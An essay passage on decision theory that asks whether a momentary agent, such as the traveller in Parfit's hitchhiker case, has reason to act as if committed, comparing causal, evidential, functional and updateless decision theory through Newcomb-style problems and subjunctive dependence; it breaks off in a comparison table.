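# Subjunctive dependence as a reason for a momentary agent to act as if committed

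## Momentary agents, norms over time and choice under prediction

Decision theory is the study of what a person should choose, given what she believes and wants. Some of its hardest cases are choices that someone else has already predicted, where the prediction has settled most of what the chooser stands to gain or lose. In such cases, defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), two fairly recent accounts of rational choice, give the unusual advice to act as you would have committed yourself to act if you had had the chance beforehand. This advice is hard to justify because following it often means giving something up after the benefit has arrived.

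The standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a traveller dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city, but only if she agrees to visit a cash machine on arrival and pay him $1,000. He cannot enforce the agreement once they arrive, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy and will leave her in the desert if he thinks she is lying. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The question is whether she should pay if he believes her and she reaches the city.

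The dollar figures stand for everything she cares about. If breaking her word would trouble her more than losing $1,000, she has an ordinary reason to pay and there is no puzzle. The story therefore works best if the traveller cares only about her life and her money.

In the city, paying makes her $1,000 poorer and gets her nothing, since the ride is over and the driver cannot take it back. In the desert, if the driver judges true and false promises equally well, a traveller who will pay has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing her life. Measured against a free ride, her expected loss is $990 + $10,000 = $10,990. A traveller who will not pay has a 99% chance of dying, an expected loss of $990,000. Being a payer is therefore worth $979,010 to her in the desert, and some hours later it costs her $1,000. Her aims are the same in both places, but in the city she knows she has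 been lucky, and her rescue no longer depends on anything still to happen.

The driver detects lies, and so can tell whether the traveller believes her promise to pay. But she could believe it and still refuse on arrival. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore assume that she is smart enough to know what she would do. If she would refuse, she cannot honestly promise to pay, so by judging her honesty the driver also predicts whether she will pay.

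### Norms at a time and norms across time

One natural answer is that she should pay because she agreed to. Setting aside the morality of promising, the idea is that a rational person carries out her plans. This is a diachronic norm, a rational requirement that links a person's attitudes or acts at different times. A synchronic norm concerns only her attitudes and options at one time, as in "Choose whichever of your present options looks best, given what you now believe and want."

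Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, gives an example involving two trades. You have a banana and I have an apple. You pay me a nickel to swap, then another nickel to swap back. Each trade may have suited your preferences when you made it, but together they look foolish, because you end up with the same banana and two fewer nickels. Any irrationality here seems to lie in how the trades fit together. Doody calls a requirement irreducibly diachronic when a person can break it without breaking any synchronic requirement. He adds that the wording of a norm can mislead. "Follow through on the plans you made yesterday" is diachronic, but "Follow through on the plans you now believe you made yesterday" is synchronic, since it mentions only what you believe today.

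In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), the philosopher Brian Hedden denies that rationality includes any basic diachronic norms. He calls this view time-slice rationality. A time-slice, or momentary agent, is a person considered at one time only, with the beliefs, aims and options she has then. Hedden builds the view from two theses. According to Synchronicity, the attitudes you ought to have at a time do not depend directly on the attitudes you have at other times. The past can still matter indirectly, through the memories and habits it has left in your present mind. According to Impartiality, when you work out what attitudes you should have, your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. Your earlier attitudes may therefore be good evidence about what to think now, but they have no authority over you.

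Impartiality rules out norms that Synchronicity alone would allow. For example, Synchronicity allows Doody's norm about the plans you now believe you made. Impartiality rules it out, because the norm gives your own past plans a weight that a stranger's plans would not have.

Hedden has two main reasons for the view. The first comes from puzzles about personal identity. Imagine a machine that destroys a woman's body in New York and builds two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. But we can work out what the Los Angeles duplicate ought to believe just by knowing what evidence she has, without settling that dispute. Hedden infers that the requirements of rationality should not mention identity over time. His second reason is a mild form of internalism, the idea that being rational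 means thinking and acting sensibly by your own lights. He argues that your own lights consist of your present mental state, which includes what you thought last week only if you have retained it.

The obvious worry is that a person who keeps changing views would then do nothing wrong. Hedden's example is Fickle Frank, a physicist who changes his favoured interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. Frank looks irrational in a way that a group of disagreeing physicists does not. Hedden argues that the physicists may differ because their evidence differs, while Frank has the same evidence at breakfast and at lunch, so his views at those times ought to agree, just as those of two people with the same evidence ought to. Stability over time is then a by-product of meeting synchronic norms at each moment. This argument depends on the strong assumption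 that one body of evidence never permits two rational opinions.

That paper deals only with belief, but Hedden had already applied the idea to action in his doctoral thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012). There he argues that your options at any moment are all and only the decisions you can make at that moment. A sequence of acts spread over time is therefore never an option, and so can't be rational or irrational. His example is another of Parfit's characters, a Russian nobleman of twenty who is a fervent leftist and knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. At sixty he will inherit $100,000. He can sign a binding contract now that sends $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at sixty he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At each age he prefers to give to his own side, whatever he does at the other age. He therefore makes both gifts, although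 they cancel out and at both ages he would rather make neither than both. Hedden argues that this result does not show that either decision, or the preferences behind it, was irrational. In the paper on belief he makes a similar point about a losing series of bets. He compares the earlier and later selves to the two suspects in a prisoner's dilemma, each of whom does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did.

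The traveller's case is stranger than the nobleman's because her values never change. In both the desert and the city, she wants to live and to keep her money. The view still applies to her, because the traveller in the desert can only decide to pay later, and the traveller in the city decides whether to pay.

Like Hedden, Moss (2015) argues in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* that there are no essentially diachronic norms of rationality. She applies this claim to choices whose outcome depends on a claim that is neither determinately true nor determinately false. The view has critics, and Hedden later conceded in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* that there might be rational requirements on extended processes such as reasoning, so long as they derive from more basic synchronic requirements.

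If Hedden and Moss are right, the fact that the traveller agreed to pay does not by itself give her a rational reason to do so, whatever morality may require. But their view does not imply that she should keep the money either. It limits a momentary agent to drawing on her present beliefs, aims and options, and leaves open how she should use these to rank her options. Hedden remarks in his thesis that his account of options does not depend on which of the two leading answers to that question is correct.

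### Causal and evidential decision theory

Those two answers are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Followers of both choose the act with the highest expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, derives both from a single formula:

EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w)

Here a is an act, w ranges over the ways the world might be, and u(w) is how much the agent values w. The term cr(w : a) is the probability of w on the supposition that she does a, which the theories define differently. In EDT it is the ordinary conditional probability of w given that she does a, so she picks the act she would be happiest to learn she had performed. In CDT it is, roughly, how likely w is to come about if she does a, with everything that her act does not cause held fixed, so she picks the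 act that would cause the best results.

Most of the time these are the same act. They differ in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box, A, holds $1,000. An opaque box, B, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. Earlier, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy forecast her choice, and put the million in box B if and only if it predicted she would take only that box. The contents of the boxes are now fixed.

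Followers of EDT take one box. Given that the agent takes only box B, it is 99% likely to be full, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she takes both, box B is only 1% likely to be full, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $999,000 for one-boxing in their discussion of EDT, which looks like a slip, since they later give $990,000 for the same calculation.) Followers of CDT take both boxes. The agent's choice cannot affect what is in box B, so for any probability p that it is full, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more. Both camps expect one-boxers to end up with more money. Defenders of CDT usually reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people.

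Yudkowsky and Soares credit a second version, the transparent Newcomb problem, to the philosopher Gary Drescher. Both boxes are see-through, and the predictor fills box B if and only if ityields a forecast that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If she walks in and sees both full, followers of CDT and EDT now agree that she should take both, for $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. The causal reasoning is the same as before, but the evidential reasoning changes because one-boxing was appealing as evidence that box B was full, and she can now see that for herself. Yudkowsky and Soares point out the odd consequence that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold before entering the room, since she expects to miss out on the $1,000,000 if she can see the boxes.

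The hitchhiker's problem has the same structure. The driver provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 if he predicts that the traveller will give up $1,000 after receiving it, and once in the city she can see that she has received it. A follower of CDT refuses to pay because paying causes nothing she wants. A follower of EDT refuses because she already knows she is safe, so learning that she had paid would only mean learning that she was $1,000 poorer. Either of them would have to lie if the driver asked her in the desert whether she would pay, and he would most likely predict her refusal and leave her to die.

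Many people would take both transparent boxes but feel that the traveller should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to framing, since the first story draws attention to money left on the table, while the second draws it to a death in the desert and makes refusing to pay a betrayal of a rescuer. If they are right, neither intuition is strong evidence, including the intuition that the traveller should pay, which favours their own view. Under FDT, which they defend, the agent pays the driver and takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem.

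### Binding, intending and acting as if bound

Followers of CDT and EDT agree that it would be good to be a payer, and they would precommit to paying if offered the chance in the desert. A precommitment is an earlier step that causally fixes or constrains a later choice. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has suggested one for the hitchhiker, a bomb that will blow off her arm in the city unless she pays. DiGiovanni quotes the suggestion in *Against dynamic consistency*, a blog post that applies Hedden's view to these cases. With the bomb in place, paying is the best option in the city on any theory. The driver can see this, so the hitchhiker gets her ride. This requires no diachronic norm, because the traveller in the desert has changed the incentives of the traveller in the city, much as one person might change another's.

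Forming an intention is different from binding oneself, though the two are easy to confuse because people usually do what they intend. *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, by Nefsky and Tenenbaum, describes someone who decides at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch and orders one at noon. According to DiGiovanni, such plans hold because usually either nothing relevant has changed between the decision and the act, or the decision has already set the behaviour in motion and there is nothing left to decide. Neither is true of the traveller, because by the time she reaches the cash machine she has learned that she is safe, and she still has to choose whether to pay. In DiGiovanni's view, her earlier intention no more obliges her to pay than one person's endorsement of a social norm obliges someone else to follow it.

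Meacham distinguishes two senses of "binding". In one, people who can bind themselves have extra acts available, each of which takes them straight to the outcome of some course of action. In the other, they have extra willpower and always do what they planned. He observes that willpower does not help someone who always follows standard decision theory. If she plans to do what the theory recommends at each step, she ends up where she would have anyway. If she plans to do something else, she cannot carry out the plan and still follow the theory. A committed follower of CDT in the desert is in this position. She can wish that she were going to pay, but she knows that when the time comes she will recalculate and keep the money.

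Some philosophers conclude that the fault lies with her circumstances. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argue that rational people who cannot bind themselves can be exploited in certain situations. Meacham turns this idea into the principle that bad results do not count against a theory if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves, and then argues that the principle is mistaken. This dispute is about how to judge a theory of choice. Even if Meacham is right to reject the principle, that alone does not give the traveller in the city a reason to hand over $1,000.

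Yudkowsky and Soares think that a momentary agent has a reason to act as if she were committed. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave, predictably, as though one had. Carlsmith asks much the same question about his bomb, wondering why one would go to all that trouble when one could just pay. An agent can act as she would have bound herself to act without a bomb, a contract or even an earlier intention. Someone who walked in on two full transparent boxes without ever having heard of the problem would still be advised to leave the $1,000. A norm of keeping one's plans would not apply to her, because she has no plan to keep.

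A defender of momentary agents is likely to object to the step from binding oneself to acting as if bound. Setting up the bomb in the desert helps cause the rescue, whereas paying in the city comes after it. In reply to Carlsmith, DiGiovanni imagines that the traveller's mother, who values her daughter's survival as much as the daughter does, meets the pair in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that the mother burn $5. Nobody would think she has a reason to do it. DiGiovanni thinks the traveller in the city is in the same position, because she is glad of the rescue but can do nothing now to make it more likely.

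A diachronic norm would remove the objection by making the traveller answerable to her earlier self, but it would give up the idea that rationality concerns the momentary agent alone. Defenders of FDT can instead reply that the traveller's choice is the output of a procedure on which the driver's earlier judgement also depended. The remaining question is whether this dependence can make it rational for a person who consults only her present beliefs, aims and options to act as she would have bound herself to act.

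## What subjunctive dependence is

The driver decided to help the traveller hours before she reached the cash machine, so her choice there cannot have caused his decision. But he based it on a prediction of what she would do, and his predictions are right 99% of the time, too often for luck. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of link "subjunctive dependence" and explain it using calculators as an example.

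### Calculators, copies and coincidences

Suppose two calculators are working out 6288 + 1048. If you see 7336 on one screen, you can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too. They agree because they compute the same sum, which has only one answer, and not because either affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the systems' behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. A function here is a rule that gives one output for each input. Strictly speaking, each calculator depends on the function and not on the other calculator. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what sort of thing a function is, and say they refer to functions only to keep the exposition simple.

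The match need not be perfect. A cosmic ray could strike one calculator and change the number on its screen, or you could misread it. Such errors weaken the link without removing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of a predictor who works from an imperfect model of an agent, whether the model is a mental picture, a page of notes or a computer simulation.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the calculators don't need a common cause, such as the factory that built them, to agree. Humans and aliens on different sides of the universe could have discovered arithmetic independently, and their calculators would still agree. Yudkowsky had already given a more careful argument in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). He imagines one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor and know the calculators' complete physical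 state, but you have not done the multiplication yourself. Someone reliable tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think each is equally likely.

In an ordinary causal model, once you know the full state of both machines, you can learn nothing more about their screens from the factory. Your remaining uncertainty about one screen should therefore be independent of your uncertainty about the other. There would then be a 25% chance that the Mongolian calculator shows 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168, and a ticket paying $100 in that event would be worth $25. Yudkowsky points out that you would not pay ten cents for it. He concludes that the model needs another variable, for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. By contrast, if you knew everything about how two people were about to throw their dice, you would learn nothing new about one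 die from seeing the other land.

The extra variable represents the uncertainty of someone who has not worked out the answer, and this uncertainty behaves much like uncertainty about a common cause. Yudkowsky warns against reading the arrows as a claim that a number physically acts on the machines. His argument about what to expect is convincing, but it does not yet give anyone a reason to treat the shared answer as something she can choose.

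If a scribe watches a calculator in Paris and writes down whatever it shows, her writing causally depends on the calculator. It also subjunctively depends on the calculator's output, because she would write something different if the output were different. (The subjunctive is the grammatical mood of "if it were".) Yudkowsky and Soares therefore count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. The scribe fits their definition awkwardly, since she copies the answer instead of computing it. They seem to rely on a broader test, namely whether something would be different if the output were different. The effects of an agent's act pass this test too, because the output of her decision procedure produces the act, which produces the effects. Someone who considers subjunctive dependence therefore considers everything that a follower of CDT considers, and sometimes more.

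Correlation alone fails the test. Suppose the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

### Changing the act or changing the output

A follower of FDT compares her options by imagining a different output of her decision function, along with changes in whatever subjunctively depends on the output. She holds everything else fixed, whereas a follower of CDT holds fixed everything that her act does not cause.

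Yudkowsky and Soares also explain this using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. The word "banana" contains three tokens of a single type, the letter a. In CDT the agent supposes a change in a token, her own act now, whereas in FDT she supposes a change in the type, the output her decision function gives for this input wherever anything computes it.

The two suppositions lead to different choices when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against her psychological twin. They sit in separate rooms and know they reason in the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A follower of CDT holds her twin's choice fixed, sees that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, and defects. Her twin does the same, so each gets $1,000.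 A follower of FDT treats both choices as outputs of one function. She compares what happens if both cooperate with what happens if both defect, and she cooperates.

The agent keeps her decision procedure and asks what would follow if it reached a different conclusion, not what would follow if she used another procedure. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, sum up the method as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action", but they add that FDT is still a theory about which act to perform. The agent compares acts by supposing that the algorithm's output is different. This supposition is odd, because a function could no more have given another output than 6288 + 1048 could have been 3159. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible "if" clauses counterpossibles, and they disagree about whether they make sense.

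### The formula

To make the theory exact, Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causes and effects as a graph. Each variable is a point on the graph, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. To find out what would happen if a variable had a certain value, you set it to that value by hand, follow the arrows forward and recalculate everything they lead to. You leave all the other variables alone. Pearl calls this operation "do". In CDT, the agent applies it to her act:

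CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

In FDT, she applies it to the output of her decision procedure:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The symbols in the second formula have these meanings:

- P is the agent's probability distribution, which describes how likely she thinks various things are. It covers the outputs of mathematical functions as well as ordinary events, so she can be unsure what 678 × 987 comes to.
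- G is her graph of what depends on what. In CDT it contains only causal arrows, but in FDT it also contains arrows for logical and mathematical dependence.
- x is everything she has observed.
- a is one of the acts open to her, and "argmaxₐ" picks out the act for which the quantity after it is greatest.
- V is the value of the outcome to her, and E stands for its expected value.
- The vertical bar means "on the supposition that", and "do" is Pearl's operation.
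- FDT(P, G, x) appears twice. On the left it is the act the agent ends up choosing. Inside the brackets it is a variable in her own model, which stands for whatever FDT gives as output when the inputs are P, G and x. Yudkowsky and Soares underline the inputs there to mark the difference.

The formula isn't circular, because the agent can use it without already knowing what she will choose. She needs only a variable that stands for her choice, just as you can write "the answer to 678 × 987" before doing the multiplication. Her model also has to contain a description of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, which provides a way to build such models.

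Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, such as multiplication, which gives different results for different numbers, from a computation, such as 678 × 987, which has only one result. Similarly, FDT as a general method leads to different acts in different situations, but it has only one correct output once all three inputs, P, G and x, are filled in.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that FDT departs from CDT in two ways. First, the agent sets the output of her decision procedure instead of her physical act. Second, she does not condition on what she has seen. CDT's formula includes the term "Obs = x", which removes every possibility that conflicts with her observation. FDT's formula has no such term, and x is only an input to the function. If she had observed y, she would have set the variable FDT(P, G, y) instead of FDT(P, G, x).

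In the transparent Newcomb problem, for example, her graph has one variable for what her procedure outputs on seeing a full box and another for what it outputs on seeing an empty one. When she looks at the box, she learns which of these outputs she is now choosing, but the probabilities she uses to compare her options stay the same. She will therefore leave $1,000 behind even when she sees that box B is full.

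### Newcomb's problem

In the original Newcomb's problem, box B is opaque and the agent observes nothing relevant, so we can leave out x. Her graph has an arrow from FDT(P, G) to her act and another from FDT(P, G) to the predictor's forecast. The forecast determines what is in box B, and what she wins depends on both her act and the box's contents.

First she sets the output to "take one box". Her act changes to match, and because the predictor is 99% accurate, the chance that box B is full becomes 99%. Then she sets the output to "take both boxes", and the chance becomes 1%. By the same arithmetic as in EDT, her expected winnings are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so she takes one box. In the graph used by a follower of CDT, no arrow runs from her act to the forecast, so setting her act doesn't change the chance that box B is full, and she takes both.

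The predictor does not have to be nearly this accurate. If it is right with probability q, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking one box is better whenever q is above 50.05%. The arrow to the forecast matters far more than the predictor's exact accuracy, and the agent is justified in drawing that arrow only if the predictor succeeds by modelling how she decides.

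A follower of EDT calculates her totals by treating her act as evidence about the box, so any equally strong correlation would give the same totals. Her method also fails if she is already certain what she will do. If she is sure she will take both boxes, she gives taking one box a probability of zero, and she cannot condition on an event with probability zero. A follower of FDT avoids this problem because she sets the output directly, regardless of how likely she thought it was.

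This also explains why she does not change her mind at the last moment and take the extra $1,000. She knows that she is the sort of person who takes one box, so she is 99% sure that box B is full. But to consider taking both boxes, she has to suppose that her procedure outputs "take both boxes", and if it did, the predictor would probably have left box B empty.

In the agent's model, the earlier forecast and her later act both depend on the same function, whose output isn't tied to any particular time. She therefore doesn't need to believe that her choice sends a signal into the past. Soares and Levinstein note that the predictor could have made the forecast before she was born.

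A defender of CDT will reply that taking both boxes is the dominant choice, because it yields $1,000 more whatever is in box B. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the agent should not hold the forecast fixed when she compares her choices. If she instead holds fixed the dependence between her output and the forecast, switching to two boxes makes her worse off. They are right that the dominance argument assumes CDT's way of imagining a different choice, but this does not show that FDT's way is better. They argue for that by comparing how much utility followers of each theory can expect.

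### Correlations that make no difference

FDT would be hard to tell apart from EDT if its followers took every correlation into account. The smoking lesion problem is the standard example of a correlation they ignore. In it, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a 99% chance of fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion have a 1% chance, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. A follower of EDT refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A follower of FDT smokes, because the lesion does not compute her decision function or contain a model of it, so her chance of cancer is the same whether she supposes that the function outputs "smoke" or "refrain".

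| | Contents of box B in Newcomb's problem | Cancer in the smoking lesion problem |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Vary with the choice | Varies with the choice |
| CDT | Held fixed | Held fixed |
| FDT | Vary with the choice | Held fixed |

Some philosophers, including Allan Gibbard and William Harper, have held that the two problems have the same structure, so nobody could consistently take one box and smoke. Yudkowsky replies that even a follower of CDT would treat them differently if she could bind herself in advance. She would commit to taking one box before the predictor acts, because that would cause the predictor to fill box B, but she would see no point in committing not to smoke. This is good evidence that the problems differ, though a follower of CDT can accept it and still say that the difference disappears once the predictor has made the forecast.

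The smoking lesion is not a very good example, because the agent has to be unsure of her own desires. Otherwise she could tell from her craving whether she probably has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon it, and Soares and Levinstein prefer a case about blackmail. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether she has them writes to ask for $1,000. He sends the letter only if either she has no termites and will pay on receiving it, or she has termites and will not pay.

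Once the letter has arrived, paying is conclusive evidence that the house is sound, so a follower of EDT pays. A follower of FDT refuses, because a different output from her procedure would change the circumstances in which the letter is sent but not whether the house has termites. Her graph therefore has an arrow from the output to the letter but none to the termites. A follower of CDT also refuses, but she treats the letter's arrival as a fixed fact.

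### From Dai and Yudkowsky to FDT

FDT grew out of an online discussion in which Yudkowsky and Wei Dai, a computer engineer, worked on related theories. In 2009 Dai asked his readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives memories and sense data and returns a choice. Any larger program that runs this algorithm will receive the same choice from it. The choice also has consequences for programs that only run something logically equivalent. Dai treated the physical world as a program with the algorithm embedded in it, possibly in several places. He proposed that the algorithm return whichever output has the best expected results across all the worlds it might be part of, without first updating its probabilities on what it has observed. This proposal became known as updateless decision theory.

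Yudkowsky responded with a blog post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, summarizing a theory he had been developing. His one-sentence version begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", and he extends this to every other instance or simulation of the computation. His longer 2010 treatment adds to Pearl's graphs the variable for the result of a computation, which he defends with the example of the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune. It also adds the agent's own decision to the graphs as the result of a computation.

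Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. In both earlier theories, the agent chooses an output rather than a physical act. FDT's treatment of observations is closer to Dai's, since in Yudkowsky's summary the agent still conditions on the known starting state of her computation. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published later in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) explain subjunctive dependence by saying that different implementations of a function have "identical results for logical rather than causal reasons".

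### Where the graph comes from

The formula for FDT takes the graph G as an input and does not include a method for drawing it. Pearl has worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and that it may not be possible within Pearl's framework. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. They also considered dropping the graph and having the agent suppose that a logical statement such as "FDT gives the output a" is true, but they did not know how to define that operation either.

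In Newcomb's problem the gap matters little, because the story describes a predictor who models the agent. Other cases are less clear. Soares and Levinstein discuss philosopher Andy Egan's example of an agent who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button, and she very much wants to live. Soares and Levinstein think the most natural graph has an arrow from her decision procedure to whether she is a psychopath, on the grounds that psychopaths just are people who would do such things. On that graph, she should not press the button. They mention another graph in which psychopathy partly controls her actions but is not affected by her decision procedure. On that graph, pressing the button would not make her more likely to be a psychopath, so her choice would depend on how likely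 she already was to be one.

The answer therefore depends on where the arrows go, and for now defenders of FDT place them by judgement. A critic may suspect that they draw whichever graph gives the answer they already favour. Yudkowsky replies in his blog post that CDT is no better off, because its defenders usually take for granted the facts about what would happen if the agent acted differently. That is a fair point about how philosophers present CDT, but followers of CDT have some way to check their causal arrows, using Pearl's methods, and there is no comparable way to check the logical arrows in FDT.

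Yudkowsky also lists kinds of dependence that his theory does not yet cover. These include dependence between computations that are only uncertainly correlated, and dependence that arises when one computation reasons about another in the abstract without simulating it. Soares and Levinstein add that FDT needs an account of when two different algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together. It may well need one for the hitchhiker's driver, since he detects lies and need not run anything like a copy of the traveller's reasoning.

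## The argument that a momentary agent can act as if committed

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, followers of FDT have no need of binding precommitments because they can adopt the best predisposition "on the fly". If so, the traveller has her reason to pay at the cash machine, whatever she did or decided in the desert. One way to spell this out is as an argument with six premises:

1. Requirements of rationality apply to a person at a single moment and concern only the beliefs, aims and options she has then.
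2. Her options at that moment are the possible outputs of her decision algorithm for the input it has now.
3. An accurate earlier prediction of her choice computed that same output.
4. She should compare her options by asking what would be the case if the output were different, counting everything that subjunctively depends on it.
5. In this comparison she should use her prior, and not the probabilities she would get by conditioning on what she now observes.
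6. What she chooses is a policy, a rule that assigns a choice to every observation she might make.

The conclusion is that she should act as she would have committed herself to act. The argument uses no norm that binds a person's later selves.

The first premise comes from Hedden and Moss; Yudkowsky and Soares do not present FDT as a thesis about momentary agents. The second premise is the core of FDT, and it fits fairly well with Hedden's view that a person's options are the decisions she can make at the time. Followers of FDT add that such a decision is the output of a function that something else may also compute. Soares and Levinstein are the most open about what follows. They argue that in the twin prisoner's dilemma you control your algorithm's output, because you are free to cooperate or defect, and so you also control your twin's output, which comes from the same algorithm. They extend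 this to predictions, including earlier ones, on the grounds that "Subjunctive dependence is not time-sensitive", which gives the third premise. Opponents read FDT the same way. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a defence of CDT, describes FDT as choosing what your decision function should output while remembering that the function may also be in use "elsewhere and elsewhen".

Yudkowsky and Soares call the fourth premise the important assumption behind their theory. The fifth is built into their formula, which has no term for conditioning on an observation, and they accept that an agent who follows the formula may do badly in the world she observes. The sixth appears only in two notes, as the version of FDT they prefer. It extends the second premise from one output to a set of outputs, which they think matters only in some problems with several agents. It makes no difference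 to the traveller, because she has nothing to decide if the driver leaves her in the desert. All six premises are controversial.

### The traveller's calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares apply their formula to the transparent Newcomb problem but not to the hitchhiker's problem. They call taking one box "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver, so the same method should work for the hitchhiker's problem too.

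The traveller sets the variable for what her procedure outputs on reaching the city, and the probability that the driver believes her promise changes with it. The expected values are therefore the same as in the desert, −$10,990 for paying and −$990,000 for refusing. If she conditioned on being in the city, the ride would be certain whether or not she paid, and refusing would have the higher expected value.

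| Output in the city | Value by the prior | Value given that she is in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$10,990 | −$1,000 |
| Refuse | −$990,000 | $0 |

Paying can be better even if the driver is far less than 99% accurate. If he judges true and false promises equally well, he only needs to be right more than about 50.03% of the time. If he judges one kind better than the other, let t be the chance that he gives a ride to someone who will pay, and f the chance that he gives one to someone who won't. Paying is then better whenever t − f is greater than t/1,000. So it is still better if he takes 99% of payers and 98.8% of refusers, but not if he takes 99% of both, because then his decision doesn't depend on what she is going to do.

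In the city, then, her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. She knows she is safe. The thinking she is doing now is what her decision procedure does when it has that information.
2. In the desert, the driver judged whether her promise was honest. It was honest only if she foresaw that this thinking would end in paying.
3. Suppose it does end in paying. Then she could promise honestly, the driver probably believed her, and the value is −$10,990.
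4. Suppose it ends in refusing. Then she would have foreseen that too, her promise would have been a lie, and the driver would probably have left her to die. The value is −$990,000.
5. The first supposition is better, so the procedure ends in paying, and she pays.

The fourth step is the strange one, because she imagines, while standing at a cash machine, that she is probably dead. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the same oddity in the transparent Newcomb problem. When their follower of FDT sees a full box and imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a situation in which she would probably have seen an empty one. She describes her current line of thought as one that the predictor is predicting and that is "(maybe) implemented by my body". If her decision procedure's output for a full box were "take both", the predictor would still have worked out that output, but her body would probably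 never have run the procedure on that input.

None of the traveller's five steps treats her promise as binding. The promise matters only because it gave the driver something to judge, and she would reason the same way if he had read her character without asking for one. The traveller in the desert doesn't have to make the later choice either. She can promise honestly because she expects to find this reasoning convincing when she reaches the city. DiGiovanni imagines a defender of updatelessness who likewise expects her later self to take one box because she will recognise that as rational. He replies that the later self gains nothing by her own standards. The earlier self's confidence is justified only if the reasoning in the city is good, so the defender cannot use that confidence to show that paying is rational.

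Yudkowsky and Soares treat ordinary plans in much the same way. They describe someone who would gain the equivalent of $1,000,000 from getting fit, which takes a few dozen trips to the gym, and who values skipping any one trip at $1,000. A follower of CDT skips, because going today is neither necessary nor sufficient to make her go next week. A follower of FDT reasons that if next week's decision has no relevant differences from today's, she should expect to make the same choice every week that she makes today, so she goes. She treats her later self as she would treat a twin in another room, with no obligation on either side. The assumption that there are no relevant differences is a strong one, because a person who has already gone thirty times is in a different position from a beginner.

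Another of their examples shows that a follower of FDT is acting on the numbers and not on a general loyalty to plans. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the victim, unless the victim pays $1,000. She runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If she wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs the victim $900 on average. That is less than $1,000, so a follower of FDT refuses even with the letter in her hand. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and she would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the second figure as 0.011%, which seems to be a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110.)

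### Why dependence is not enough

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate two ideas that FDT combines. Their graphs include a variable for what the agent does and another for her decision rule, which fixes what she does on each observation. They sort theories by whether the agent follows logical arrows as well as causal ones, and by whether the theory is "updateful", meaning that she conditions on what she has seen. FDT follows logical arrows and is updateless. Changing one of these features at a time gives updateful FDT and updateless CDT.

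| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
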